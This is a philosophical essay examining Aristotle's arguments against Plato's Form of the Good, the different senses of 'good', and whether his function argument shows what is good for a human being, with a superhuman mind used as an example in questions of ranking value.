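# Aristotle's rejection of Plato's Form of the Good, and whether things are good only as members of a kind

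## What is in dispute when we ask whether something is simply good?

Plato held that all good things owe their goodness to one source. His student Aristotle denied this, and in the twentieth century several philosophers argued that "good" means nothing until we know what sort of thing we are judging. The disagreement belongs to the theory of value, the part of philosophy that studies goodness in general. Much depends on it, including whether anyone can truly say that one sort of being is better than another.

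A kitchen knife is good if it is sharp, keeps its edge and sits well in the hand. A good fish, judged as a fish, swims, feeds and breeds as fish of its sort do. A good human being is harder to describe, though most people would count honesty, courage and some sense among its main qualities. A superhuman mind would be a being, artificial or not, whose intellectual abilities far exceed those of any human. If someone says that such a mind is better than the knife, the fish and the human being, in what way is it supposed to be better?

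The speaker may only mean that the mind is better at reasoning. Few people would dispute that, just as few would dispute that fish are better than humans at breathing under water. She may mean that the mind is a better example of its kind than most humans are of theirs, in the way that an excellent knife is a better example of a knife than a sick trout is of a trout. Usually, though, people who talk this way mean that the mind is simply better, and that even the most admirable human being ranks below it. That claim can be true only if "better" can be used without a noun or a "for" after it, and philosophers disagree about whether it can.

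### Four uses of "good"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Value Theory* (2008, revised 2025) begins with ordinary sentences such as "that is a good knife," "Jack is a good thief," "it is good that you came," and "too much cholesterol is bad for your health," and sorts them by grammar. For the ranking of beings, what a speaker claims matters more than the grammar, and there are four claims to distinguish.

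When we call something good, we often mean that it is good of its kind. A kind is a sort of thing, such as knife, fish or human being, and something is good of its kind when it meets the standard set by what it is. A blunt knife falls short of its standard, but a blunt spoon doesn't, because a spoon doesn't need an edge. One individual can belong to several kinds, so we have to know which one the speaker has in mind. Jack, for example, may be an excellent thief and a rotten man. Used this way, "good" depends on its noun for its meaning, and the British philosopher Peter Geach argued in 1956 that it always does.

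Saying that something is good for someone, by contrast, means that it benefits some being, as water benefits a plant or a talk with a friend benefits a lonely man. When the being is a person, philosophers usually speak of welfare or well-being. Everyday speech uses "for" more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an outfit that won't be good for your tan line, though a tan line has no welfare. A fishmonger's "good fish" also has more to do with benefit than with kind. She means that the fish is fresh and good to eat, not that it is doing well as a fish.

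Some things are good as ends. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard division between ends, which people value for their own sake, and means, which they value for promoting those ends. Money buys a house near a decent school, the school provides an education, and the education leads to something else. Many philosophers have argued that this series must stop at something worth having for itself, and pleasure and knowledge are the usual candidates. The common label for such things, "intrinsically good", can mislead, because a thing may be worth having for its own sake partly due to its relation to something else, as a dead friend's pen might be.

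The remaining sense is plain goodness, which philosophers also call "good simpliciter" or "absolute goodness". Something good in this sense is good without qualification, not as a thing of some kind or for someone. Suppose there is a cavern of crystals that no creature will ever enter, and someone says its existence isn't good for anybody, just good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two attempts to explain what she could mean. On the first, "simply good" means good from the point of view of the universe, but it is unclear how a universe could have a point of view. On the second, what is simply good is the sum of what is good for everyone. This is easier to understand, but it gives the cavern no value, so it seems to replace her claim rather than explain it.

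Her claim was about a state of affairs, namely that the cavern exists. Many philosophers think that only states of affairs could be simply good. The claim about the superhuman mind was about a being. A person could believe that such a mind would be superior to us and also that its existence would be a disaster.

Being simply good is different from being good as an end, though readers tend to confuse the two. An hour of pleasure may be worth having for its own sake even if all its value lies in benefiting the person who has it. In *Good-For and Good-Simpliciter*, Abma asks whether the value of things that are good as ends lies in benefiting someone, whether they are good simpliciter, or whether both sorts of value exist. He reports that purely conceptual arguments that one or the other is incoherent or superfluous have not been decisive.

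These uses of "good" are easy to tell apart in practice. A good thief is good of his kind but bad for the people he steals from, and we can grant his skill without thinking it good that he has it. Rain is good for crops, but rain has no standard to meet as rain, and the farmer wants it only for the harvest. A sharp knife in a drawer that nobody opens is a good knife but benefits no one. An hour of pleasure may be worth having for itself but bad for someone on balance if it makes her fail an exam. Only plain goodness is hard to illustrate on its own. Whatever example its defenders choose, an opponent can look for a beneficiary or a kind that they left unmentioned.

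None of this rules out a common root. Good drinks, strategies, arguments and artworks seem to have little in common, and *On Goodness* (2020) treats it as an open metaphysical question whether they share any single thing. Rowland (2016), in *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness*, thinks there must be a common element. He analyses plain goodness, goodness for someone and goodness of a kind all in terms of reasons that certain people have to take a favourable attitude. *The form of good* (2026) leans the other way about language, arguing that the various constructions with "good" really do differ and do not share one underlying form.

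Even if Rowland is right, a common formula for goodness doesn't by itself give us a common scale for comparing good things. Cooks may have reasons to favour this knife, and biologists to favour that trout, but it doesn't follow that the knife is better than the trout or that the trout is better than the knife.

### Function, virtue and the Form of the Good

If a thing can be good of its kind, something must set the standard. In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, the standard is the thing's function (*ergon*), which Socrates defines as the work that only it can do, or that it does better than anything else. We see only with our eyes, so seeing is their function. We could cut a vine-branch with a dagger or a chisel, but a pruning-hook does it better, so cutting vine-branches is the pruning-hook's function. Because the definition is comparative, a tool could in principle lose its function to a better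 tool.

Plato then says that a virtue (*arete*) is the quality that lets a thing perform its function well, and that the corresponding defect makes it perform badly. A virtue in this sense need not be moral, since sharpness is a virtue in a knife. This account works well for tools and organs, but it is much less clear whether a human being has a function in the same sense, and Aristotle's ethics depends on the answer.

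By the sixth book of the Republic, the subject has changed. In Paul Shorey's translation of 1930–37, Socrates reminds his companions that we speak of many beautiful things and many good things, and that we also posit a single beauty and a single "good that is only and merely good". Each of these single things is a Form. Shorey's word is "idea", but a Form exists independently of anyone's thoughts. It does not change, and the many things resemble it or share in it. Socrates says that we can see the many things but not think them, whereas we can think the Forms but not see them.

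Socrates calls knowledge of the Form of the Good the greatest study, because just things and all other things become useful by reference to it, and without it no other knowledge or possession would benefit us. He rejects two popular accounts of what the good is. Most people say it is pleasure, but they have to admit that some pleasures are bad, so they end up calling the same things both good and bad. More refined people say it is knowledge, but when asked what the knowledge is of, they answer "of the good", which makes their account circular. He adds that many people will settle for seeming just, but nobody is content with what only seems good.

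Socrates will not define the good himself, but he compares it to the sun. Eyes need light to see coloured objects, and the sun supplies it. In the same way, the Good gives the objects of knowledge their truth and gives the knower the power to know them. Living things also owe the sun their birth, growth and nourishment. To the amusement of his companion Glaucon, Socrates says that the objects of knowledge likewise owe the Good their existence and essence, while the Good itself is not an essence but lies beyond essence "in dignity and surpassing power".

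Plato also says, in Book VII of the Republic, that anyone who means to act rationally, in private or public life, must keep the Form of the Good in view. The rulers of his ideal city reach it only at fifty, after long training in mathematics and argument and fifteen years in office. They then use it as a pattern for ordering the city, its citizens and themselves.

Scholars disagree about how much Plato's Form of the Good has to do with plain goodness. *The Idea of the Good*, a chapter that defends a strong reading, takes the Good to be the first principle of everything, which explains why all the Forms exist and are what they are. On Terry Penner's more modest reading, the Form of the Good is just the Form of Advantage, so knowing it means knowing what is really good for oneself. That would make the Form much closer to goodness for someone than to plain goodness, and the phrase "useful and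 beneficial" in Plato's text gives this reading some support.

*The Idea of the Good* replies that the Good makes every Form knowable, including the Form of Circularity, and that it is hard to see how advantage could make circles knowable. The chapter also argues that if we tell a tyrant justice is good because it brings freedom from anxiety, he can ask whether freedom from anxiety is really good for him. He can ask the same about any other definite thing we name, so the chapter concludes that his questions can stop only at a Good beyond all definite natures. The point about circles is hard to answer. The argument about the tyrant is less convincing, because it isn't obvious why he couldn't ask the same question about a Good with no definite nature, and we could probably tell him less in reply.

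On the strong reading, Plato supplies most of what the admirer of the superhuman mind needs. A knife, a fish, a human being and a superhuman mind would all be good through the same thing, so no one would have to name a kind or a beneficiary before comparing them. To rank one above another, the admirer would also have to claim that things share in goodness to different degrees, since two things can have the same quality equally.

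### Aristotle among the Platonists

Plato taught at the Academy, the school he founded in Athens, and "the Platonists" are the philosophers who worked there with him and after him. Aristotle joined at about seventeen and stayed for about twenty years, until Plato's death, so he knew the theory of Forms from discussion as well as from books. In the *Republic*, Socrates says his companion has often heard about the Form of the Good already, which *The Idea of the Good* takes as a likely reference to conversation within the Academy.

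Some members disputed Plato's Form of the Good before anyone outside the school took up the matter. Plato's nephew Speusippus, who ran the school from 347 to 339 BC, rejected the Forms altogether, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which calls an ancient biographer's report that he kept to Plato's views simply false. According to the Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's entry *Speusippus* (2024), he held that the good is the goal of being and not its source, which reverses the comparison with the sun. Aristotle mentions contemporaries who denied that the good is among the first principles of things and held that it came in later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a fair guess that Speusippus was one of them.

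In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes as a member of Plato's circle. He says that the people who introduced the Forms are his friends and that he is sorry to have to argue against them, but that piety requires a philosopher to honour truth above his friends. He concludes that the good is not a common element corresponding to a single Form. However, he keeps the ideas of function and virtue from the first book of Plato's *Republic* and builds his own account of the human good on them. He also still believes that some beings rank higher than others, with stars above humans and humans above fish.

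It is not obvious that he can have all of this. If Sue and Huw are both good dancers, we can ask which is better, because "dancer" tells us what to compare. We have no such guide when comparing a knife with a fish. Perhaps "better" can apply without reference to a kind even if "good" cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that on the standard view "taller" is more basic than "tall", since to be tall is only to be taller than some standard or than enough other people, and that "good" may depend on "better" in the same way. In that case someone could deny that anything is simply good and still hold that some things are simply better than others. But being taller means having more height, and it is hard to say what, apart from intelligence, a superhuman mind would have more of than a human being that would make it better and not just cleverer. So it is unclear whether one kind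 of being can rank above another if nothing is simply good.

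## What are Aristotle's arguments against the Form of the Good, and do they work?

Aristotle attacks the Form of the Good in Book I, chapter 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* and in Book I, chapter 8 of the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other major work on ethics. The *Nicomachean* chapter is better known and takes up about two pages. Both chapters are so compressed that readers often have to guess at missing steps. Christopher Shields reconstructs the arguments afresh in *Fractured Goodness* (2024), since many readers think them wholly successful and many others think them complete failures. In a draft chapter, *Six Views of a View of a View of the Good*, he compares the *Nicomachean* chapter to a Rorschach test for its readers' philosophical leanings.

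The *Eudemian Ethics* states the view under attack more fully. According to Aristotle, the Platonists hold that the Form of the Good is the best of all goods, that it is first among them, and that other things are good because they share in it. They also hold that the Form is separate, meaning that it could exist without the other goods, but the other goods could not be good without it. A critic could accept some of these claims and reject others, and it is easy to lose track of which one a given argument concerns.

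### Things that come in an order

Aristotle begins with a rule that he says the Platonists followed. They posited no Form for a group in which some members are prior to others, which is why they had no Form of number in general. He then claims that good things are ordered in this way. We call substances good, which are things that exist in their own right, like a man or a horse, but we also call things good in respect of a relation, as when we call a tool useful. Substances are prior by nature to relations, because a relation can't exist without things to stand in it. So by their own rule, the Platonists should have no Form of the Good.

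The *Eudemian Ethics* gives a reason for the rule, using the series double, triple, quadruple and so on. The double is the first of these multiples. Suppose there were also a separate thing, the multiple as such, on which all the others depended. If we took it away, the double would go too, so it would be prior to the double, and the double would not be first.

The argument uses "prior" in two senses. The double is first because no other multiple comes before it in the sequence, whereas the Form would be prior because the multiples couldn't exist without it. Something can be first in a sequence and still depend on something outside it, just as the first chapter of a novel depends on the novelist, who isn't an earlier chapter. In *A Series of Goods*, another draft chapter, Shields concludes that the argument is invalid for this reason.

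Mouzala (2017), in *Aristotle's Criticism of the Platonic Idea of the Good*, finds the same confusion in the *Nicomachean* version. She argues that the Platonists' order of numbers was an order of succession, which has nothing to do with the way relations depend on substances. One could reply for Aristotle that his *Categories* explains even the priority of one to two as a kind of dependence, since if there are two things there must be one, but not the other way round. This reply works for ordinary counting, but it doesn't obviously work for the numbers the Platonists cared most about. They did not think those numbers were made up of units, so in their view two did not contain one.

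The claim that good things come in an order is just as open to objection. Even if substances are prior to relations, it doesn't follow that the goodness of a substance is prior to the goodness of a relation. Shields imagines a slave called Marcus. Nobody can be a slave without first being a human being, so the slave is in a sense posterior to the man. But if Marcus is pale, the slave and the man have the same pallor.

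Shields thinks Aristotle's materials can support a better argument. If the Form of the Good is itself good, as the Platonists say, and all good things have places in the series, then the Form has a place in it too, ahead of the rest. But this longer series of good things needs a Form of its own, which will also be good, and so on without end. The argument is similar to the "third man," a regress that Plato himself raised against the Forms in his dialogue *Parmenides*.

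This is a more respectable objection to Plato, but Aristotle mentions no regress in either chapter. It also applies to any Form that has the quality it explains, so it shows little about goodness in particular. A Platonist could avoid it by denying that the Form of the Good is one more good thing alongside health and courage, but she would then have to explain in what sense the Form is good.

### "Good" in every category

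The argument scholars discuss most uses Aristotle's categories, his list of the ten most general sorts of things, including substance, quality, quantity, relation, time and place. Aristotle thinks "being" does not mean the same thing in each category. A horse exists in its own right, whereas its colour exists only by being the colour of something.

Aristotle claims that "good" has as many senses as "being", and he gives examples from six categories. God and intellect are good substances, and the virtues are good qualities. A moderate amount is good in quantity, the useful is good in relation, the right moment is good in time, and the right location is good in place. He argues that if goodness were a single universal thing, "good" would apply in only one category. Since it applies in all of them, he concludes that there is no such thing.

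If Aristotle only means that we call things in different categories "good", the argument is bad, because many words apply to things in different categories without changing their meaning. Terence Irwin's examples are "amusing" and "strange", since both a person and a quality can be either. In his draft chapter on this argument, *Goodness Across the Categories*, Shields adds "is a member of a category", which is true of everything on the list and plainly means the same each time. Interpreters have therefore looked for a subtler argument.

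H. H. Joachim and W. F. R. Hardie took Aristotle's examples as definitions. On this reading, calling god good states part of what god is, and since god is a substance, god's goodness also belongs to the category of substance. This works well enough for god but not for Aristotle's other examples. Goodness is hardly part of the definition of a place to live, and Mouzala makes the same objection about the useful and the right moment.

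J. L. Ackrill suggested in 1977 that the argument is about the grounds on which we call things good. We call a man good because he is brave or just, and a moment good because it is opportune. On this reading, the grounds come from such different categories that "good" can't mean the same in each case. Shields offers the word "hot" as a counterexample. We may judge a stove hot because it is red, a lost hiker hot because she is in the Mojave desert, and a piece of metal hot because it is near the fire. Those grounds are a quality, a place and a relation, but "hot" has the same meaning in all three cases.

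Ackrill's defender can reply that the redness of the stove is only evidence of heat, whereas bravery is what a man's goodness consists in. This is a better argument, because a difference in what a property consists in sometimes does go with a difference in meaning, as when we call a stone hard because it is dense and a problem hard because it is difficult. But it doesn't always. Michael Woods, commenting on the *Eudemian* version, pointed out that there could be a single character F such that a good substance is a substance that is F, a good quality is a quality that is F, and a good time is a time that is F. The good things would differ as much as Aristotle likes, but their goodness would be the same. Shields thinks that Ackrill's reading fails for this reason, because it confuses the things that are good with what it is for them to be good.

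L. A. Kosman had already proposed a different reading in 1968. On his view, god, the virtues and the right moment are what we say about something when we call it good, rather than examples of things we call good. Calling Socrates good is a disguised way of saying that he is just or brave, and calling an amount good is a disguised way of saying that it is moderate. If so, there is no common quality for a Form to explain. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, hinted at something similar.

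Kosman's reading would give Aristotle the conclusion he needs, but it is hard to see why a Platonist should accept its translation of "good". Shields compares it with the sentence "the average Swede has 1.6 children", which we have to translate into a claim about totals, since no one can have 1.6 children. Nothing similar forces us to translate "good" away, and the doctrine of the categories permits the translation without requiring it. Shields concludes that the argument is incomplete. One way to complete it would be to show that "good" always needs a noun, as Geach argued.

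Aristotle's *Topics*, a handbook on debating, may support his claim that "good" has more than one sense. It lists tests for such words. One test is whether the word picks out things in different categories, and his example is "good". In food, he says, the good is what produces pleasure, in medicine it is what produces health, and in the soul it is a quality such as courage. These look like different accounts of goodness, but they could also be accounts of what makes different things good. A good knife is sharp and a good fish swims well, for example, but one account of goodness covers both, since each meets the standard set by the kind of thing it is. So someone who thinks that all goodness is relative to a kind does not have to agree with Aristotle that "good" has many senses.

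Aristotle had a separate reason for denying that beings form a single kind. We divide a kind by adding a feature, as we get human beings from animals by adding rationality. He held that the dividing feature can't itself be a member of the kind, just as rationality isn't an animal. But any feature that divided beings would itself be a being, so beings can't form a single kind. Shields finds that this argument would work for goodness only if every feature that divided good things were itself good. Medieval philosophers who thought that whatever exists is good could have accepted that. A Platonist needn't, because brevity, for example, divides some pleasures from others, and there is nothing good about brevity as such.

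### Sciences, Forms and white paint

Aristotle next argues that if all good things fell under one Form, there would be one science of them. But there are many, even within a single category. The general studies the right moment in war, and the doctor studies it in illness. Medicine deals with the right amount of food, and gymnastics with the right amount of exercise.

D. J. Allan observed, as Mouzala reports, that this shows only how many sciences there happen to be. It doesn't show that there couldn't be a single science of goods. Plato thought dialectic, the philosophical training that leads up to the Good, was such a science. It also isn't clear why many sciences should mean many objects. Sailors, surveyors and tailors all measure the same thing, length, in different ways and for different purposes.

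Aristotle then asks what the Platonists mean by adding "itself" to a word. The account of what it is to be human is the same for the "human itself" and for any particular human, so the two don't differ in so far as they are human. By the same reasoning, the "good itself" and particular goods won't differ in so far as they are good, so the Form has no better claim to goodness than an ordinary good thing.

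Aristotle assumes here, for the sake of argument, that one account of goodness fits both the Form and particular goods, although he denies this in the categories argument. That is fair in a polemic, but the weak point is his step from the claim that they share an account to the claim that they fit it equally well. A chalk circle and a geometer's circle share a definition, but the chalk circle fits it only roughly. Gerasimos Santas, whose work Mouzala draws on, takes Plato to think that only Forms satisfy their definitions completely. This is plausible for circles but less so for human beings, because the perfect human would have to be a Form with no body, and it's odd to suppose that Socrates is a poor approximation to that.

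Aristotle argues that being eternal doesn't make the Form of the Good any better, just as something that stays white for years need be no whiter than something that lasts only a day. He is right that duration doesn't intensify a quality, but Santas objects that Plato never based the Forms' superiority on their eternity alone. The comparison with whiteness also overlooks that lasting longer can give us more of a good thing, even when it doesn't make the thing better at any moment. Good health for a year is no healthier than good health for a day, but most of us would think it worth more.

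Aristotle doesn't seem to have thought that permanence was irrelevant to goodness. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he complains that the Platonists argue backwards. They start from numbers, whose goodness is in doubt, and try to prove that justice and health are good because they have a numerical structure. He says they should start from things that everybody agrees are good, such as health, strength and temperance. These all have order and stability, and unchanging things have more of both, so one could argue that unchanging things are finer still. He recommends this as the better way to argue, but he doesn't say outright that he accepts the conclusion.

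He has less patience with the Platonists' proof that the One is the good itself. They treated the One as a principle of numbers and argued that it must be the good itself because numbers aim at it. Aristotle asks how numbers could strive for anything when they aren't alive. He also denies that everything aims at one good. An eye aims at sight, he says, and a body at health.

### The Platonist reply

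A Platonist could answer much of this by narrowing the theory, and Aristotle anticipates the reply. On this version, the Form covers only things we pursue and love for themselves, and we call other things good in a secondary sense because they produce these, preserve them or ward off their opposites. Some of Aristotle's best examples then no longer count against the theory, because the useful is good only in the secondary sense, and perhaps the right moment and the right location are too.

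So he asks which things are good in themselves. His candidates are intelligence, sight, and certain pleasures and honours, which we would pursue even if nothing further came of them. If these don't count, and only the Form of the Good is good in itself, then the Form is empty, because it was supposed to explain the goodness of a class of things and the class has no other members. If they do count, then a single account of goodness must fit them all, as one account of whiteness fits both snow and the pigment white lead. But he says that honour, wisdom and pleasure each need a different account of their goodness.

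A Platonist might accept that the Form is the only thing good in itself, and say that sight and wisdom are worth pursuing for their own sake but still owe their goodness to the Form. The Form would have a purpose, because it would explain why they are worth pursuing. But "good in itself" would then have two meanings, worth pursuing for itself and good without help from anything else. Aristotle was asking about the things we pursue for themselves, so the question of whether they share a common account comes up again for sight and wisdom.

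The argument therefore depends on whether honour, wisdom and pleasure share an account of their goodness, and Aristotle asserts without argument that they don't. He says that they differ as goods, which is the claim he needs, since honour and pleasure could be different things and still be good in the same sense. But he doesn't give the three accounts, so readers can't compare them. His own illustration also supports a reply to him. A full explanation of why snow is white would mention ice, and one of why white lead is white would mention lead, but he agrees that the whiteness is the same. Someone who thinks, as Rowland does, that all goods give certain people reasons to favour them could say that wisdom and pleasure are likewise good in the same sense, though different things make them good.

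The claim still has some intuitive force. We explain what is good about being honoured by talking about the judgement of people we respect, and what is good about a hot bath by talking about how it feels. It is hard to find anything informative that is true of both. A critic can reasonably ask the Platonist to name the shared quality, which Plato's Socrates declines to define.

### Other ways to share a name

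Aristotle himself asks why we call all good things "good" if they don't share an account. To follow his brief answer, we need two terms from the opening of his *Categories*. Things are synonymous when they share both a name and the account that goes with it, as a human being and a fish do when we call them both animals. They are homonymous when they share the name but the accounts differ, as with a river bank and a savings bank. Shields adds that the single account must not contain an "or", since otherwise we could make any two things synonymous by joining their accounts with one.

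Aristotle has been denying that good things are synonymous, but he doesn't think they share a name by accident, as the two sorts of bank do. He suggests that they might all derive from one good or all contribute to one good. Scholars usually connect this suggestion with what Aristotle elsewhere describes as being said with reference to one thing (*pros hen*). His standard example is "healthy". A body is healthy when it is in a certain condition. Food is healthy because it brings that condition about, and a complexion is healthy because it is a sign of it. The accounts differ, but each mentions the health of a body, which is the central case. If "good" worked like this, there would be a central good, and every other good would count as good through some connection with it.

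The remaining possibility is analogy, meaning a proportion such as "sight is to the body as intellect is to the soul". Analogy needs no central case, because sight can be good in the body without having anything to do with the soul. Aristotle introduces analogy with the words "or are they rather", which suggests a preference, but then he drops the subject and says that it belongs to another branch of philosophy. He doesn't discuss here whether goods related in either of these ways can be ranked against each other.

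Each option has a difficulty. If things are called good by reference to one thing, that would undermine the argument from the sciences. In the *Metaphysics* Aristotle says that a single science can study everything healthy, and another can study everything that has being, because within each group all the accounts refer to one central case. Shields points out in *Goodness qua Goodness* that if goodness has the same structure, there could be a single science of goodness too. The *Eudemian Ethics*, however, says that there is no single science of being or of the good.

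G. E. L. Owen explained the conflict by supposing that when Aristotle wrote the *Eudemian Ethics*, he already understood words like "medical" in this way but had not yet thought to apply the idea to words as general as "being" and "good". Mouzala prefers the Byzantine commentator Eustratius's solution, in which one science studies goods in so far as they all refer to one thing, and separate sciences study each of them for what it is. That division is sensible, but it concedes to the Platonist most of what Aristotle used the argument from the sciences to deny.

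Appealing to analogy may bring back a common account of goodness. If sight does for the body what intellect does for the soul, then both do something in common, and we could try to define goodness as doing that for whatever has it. Aristotle would presumably answer that a shared proportion is not enough to count as an account of what a thing is. He may be right, but he doesn't argue for this in either chapter, and a Platonist who only wanted one thing to be true of all goods might accept a proportion.

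### The weaver and the doctor

Aristotle's final argument does not depend on the others. Even if there is one good that all good things share, or one that exists separately, nobody could do it or get it, and ethics is the search for a good that human beings can attain.

The obvious reply is that knowing the Form would give us a pattern, which would help us recognise the things that are good for us. Aristotle admits that this is plausible, but he says it doesn't fit the way the crafts work. Craftsmen all aim at some good and try to supply what is missing, yet none of them tries to learn about the Form, which would be strange if knowing it were so helpful. He can't see how knowing the good itself would make a weaver or a carpenter better at his job. A doctor studies human health, or really the health of a particular patient, rather than health in general, since he treats people one at a time.

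Aristotle is surely right about weavers. Doctors are a weaker example, because they treat individuals but first learn a great deal of general science, much of it discovered by people who had no patient in mind. It also isn't clear that the argument counts against Plato, who recommended the Form to the rulers of a city. A weaver knows how to make a cloak and a general knows how to win a battle, but neither learns from his craft whether a city should spend its money on cloaks or ships. Someone has to compare the goods that different crafts produce, and a general understanding of goodness might help with that.

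Aristotle has his own answer to the problem of the ruler. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he says that the art of governing, together with household management and practical wisdom, should direct the other crafts, and that this requires a grasp of the end of human action. Once a teacher has defined the end, he can show why other things are good as means to it, as a doctor can show that a treatment is good once we know what health is. This is an attractive alternative to the Form, and it explains how we can weigh cloaks against ships without knowing what is common to every good thing in the universe. It also limits the comparison to things that matter for human life. And even a wholly useless Form might exist, so the practical argument does not refute the Platonists' account of the world.

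### What Aristotle has refuted

The *Eudemian Ethics* distinguishes what all goods have in common from the best good, a distinction the *Nicomachean* chapter doesn't emphasize. The Platonists wanted one thing to be both, and Aristotle argues that nothing can be. Whatever is common to all goods is found even in a small good, so it can't be the best thing there is. The common element also exists in the things that share it, whereas the Form is supposed to exist apart from them. A Platonist will reply that small goods have only a share or likeness of the Form, but must then explain what sharing is. I suspect this is a stronger objection to Plato than the argument from the categories, because it doesn't depend on any theory about the senses of "good".

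Separating the two roles also leaves room for a supreme good that is not a shared quality. Aristotle's examples of good substances are god and intellect. He says in the *Eudemian Ethics* that some beings never change and that these perhaps have the best nature of all, and he divides goods into those that human action can achieve and those that it can't. In the *Nicomachean* chapter he says only that a separate good would be out of our reach, which is no reason to think that there isn't one. Mouzala records Allan's observation that in the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle takes over the Platonists' expression "the good itself" and applies it to the end of human action.

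Aristotle, then, is attacking both the idea that all good things share a single goodness and the Form that was supposed to explain it. He hasn't proved his case against the shared goodness, since the argument from the categories has a gap and he gives no argument for his claim about honour, wisdom and pleasure. Shields concludes in *Good, Bad, Better, Worse* that the criticisms raise real difficulties for Plato but leave him able to reply, and that seems fair.

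Aristotle does not say in either chapter that a thing can be good only as a member of its kind or only for someone. When he calls god good, he names no standard for gods and no one who benefits. If "good" has many senses, things could be good without qualification in several of them, so using these chapters to argue that nothing is good without qualification requires a further premise.

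## Does the function argument show what is good, or only what is good for a human being?

After rejecting the Form of the Good, Aristotle returns to the good that human action can achieve. In Book I, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he notes that doctors aim at health, generals at victory and builders at a house, and he looks for the end of everything we do. Happiness (*eudaimonia*) seems to be that end, since we always choose it for itself and never as a means to something else. But he admits that calling happiness the best good sounds like a platitude, because people who agree on the word may disagree about what a happy life contains. To be more definite, he turns to the function of a human being. We can set out his argument (1097b22 to 1098a20 in the standard numbering) in eight steps.

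1. When something has a function or a characteristic action, its good lies in that function. Aristotle's examples are flautists, sculptors and other craftsmen.
2. So if human beings have a function, the human good lies in it.
3. Carpenters and shoemakers have functions, and so do eyes, hands and feet. It would be strange if a human being had none.
4. The function must be peculiar to human beings. This excludes nutrition and growth, which we share with plants, and perception, which we share with horses, oxen and every other animal.
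5. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason.
6. A harpist and a good harpist have the same function, but the good harpist performs it well. Likewise, a good human being does well what human beings do.
7. We do something well when we do it in accordance with the virtue that belongs to it.
8. Therefore the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, or, if there are several virtues, in accordance with the best and most complete, over a complete life.

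Aristotle uses "soul" to mean everything that makes a creature alive, including its ability to digest food. He insists that the human good is an activity because a person can have virtues while asleep, when they do no good to anyone. He compares this to the Olympic games, where the wreaths go to people who compete rather than to the strongest people present.

### Do human beings have a function?

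Aristotle gives two brief reasons for thinking that human beings have a function, both in the form of questions. Boise State University's *The Function Argument* (2021), a teaching handout, restates them as arguments that denying this would be absurd. The first is that every craftsman is essentially a human being, so it would be absurd to grant a function to the carpenter and deny one to the human being. The second is that the human body consists of organs, so it would be absurd to grant functions to the organs and deny one to the whole. Neither inference is safe. A man may become a carpenter because somebody needs tables, but it doesn't follow that he has a function simply as a human being. Similarly, a dozen tools in a kitchen drawer may each have a function even though the collection has none.

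The word "function" also makes Aristotle's claim sound more ambitious than it needs to be, because modern readers think of a purpose and wonder who gave it to us. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, draws on his account of form and matter to argue that a thing's function is how it does what it does. Human beings do things by making rational choices. On this reading, Aristotle needs to claim only that human beings have some characteristic way of living, which few people would deny. *Essentialism and Pluralism in Aristotle's Function Argument* takes a similarly modest view of the argument's first stage, which requires a reader only to treat "human being" as a logical category, find the property unique to it, and ask what activity goes with that property.

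However, the modest reading makes the rest of the argument harder to defend. A knife should obviously cut well, because cutting is its purpose. But if rational choice is only our characteristic way of doing things, and not our purpose, we need a further reason to think that our good lies in choosing well.

### Glassen's objection

In a 1957 article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, P. Glassen accused Aristotle of a fallacy. According to the blog post *Aristotle and Immoralism* (2005), which explains the charge, Aristotle meant to say what is good for a human being, but his argument seems to establish only what a good human being is. A good human being does well what human beings characteristically do, but it doesn't follow that she benefits from it.

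Being a good member of a kind may not be good for the individual. Lee's *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics* illustrates this with a species of spider in which the female eats the male after mating. A male who courts successfully and passes on his genes may be an excellent specimen, but he might have done better for himself by staying away. The human counterpart would be a soldier who dies young because he is brave.

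Aristotle says that "the good" and "the well" of a flautist lie in the playing, as if these were the same. But playing well makes someone a good flautist even if it isn't good for her, since the hours of practice may be ruining her wrists. The two are easy to confuse in Greek, where the phrase for "doing well" can mean either acting well or faring well. In the next chapter, Aristotle supports his definition by noting that people describe the happy man as one who lives well and does well.

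*Aristotle and Immoralism* reports that David Bostock seems to consider this gap in the argument to be the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while others are not bothered by it at all. Aristotle's defenders have proposed several premises that would close the gap.

Kathleen Wilkes answered in 1980 by appealing to practical wisdom (*phronesis*), the virtue of reasoning well about how to live. If our function is to reason, and reasoning well includes working out how to make one's own life go well, then a good human being will tend to get what is good for her. Lee objects that Aristotle has said nothing about practical wisdom by this point in the work. That seems a minor fault, since Aristotle calls his definition an outline and expects to fill in the details later. A more serious difficulty is that a swindler can be very good at working out what benefits him. If we say that he lacks practical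 wisdom because he has the wrong aims, we need a reason to think that the right aims would be good for him, and Glassen doubted that they would be.

Jennifer Whiting's 1988 defence relies, roughly, on the premise that what is good for a member of a natural kind depends on the essence of that kind, whatever the individual wants. This answers the flautist example, because flautists are not a natural kind and nobody is essentially a flautist. But spiders are a natural kind, so the premise applies to them. A defender could say that mating is good for the male spider even though it kills him, but most people would find that hard to believe.

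Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, quotes Rachel Barney's premise that a thing's flourishing as a member of a kind consists in performing the function of that kind well. Gavin Lawrence has a similar premise about success. The words "as a member of a kind" matter because a flautist flourishes as a flautist by playing well, but she is also a human being, so playing can still be bad for her. She is not anything more basic than a human being, so it is hard to see how flourishing as a human being could be bad for her in the same way. This is probably the most promising reply, but it assumes that she has no interests apart from those she has as a human being, and someone about to die bravely at twenty may doubt that.

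Korsgaard argues that a rational action expresses the agent's own conception of what is worth doing for the sake of what, and that the human good consists in acting this way and is not merely a result of it. In a lecture handout on the University of Oxford's website, she quotes Aristotle's remark about the flautist as an account of what is good for an entity, so she doesn't think he has changed the subject. Her view of rational action helps explain why acting rationally matters to the person who does it. But a miser's choices also express his conception of what is worth doing. To show that the miser is missing something, she has to connect rational activity with the moral virtues, which is the subject of her *Aristotle on Function and Virtue* (2008).

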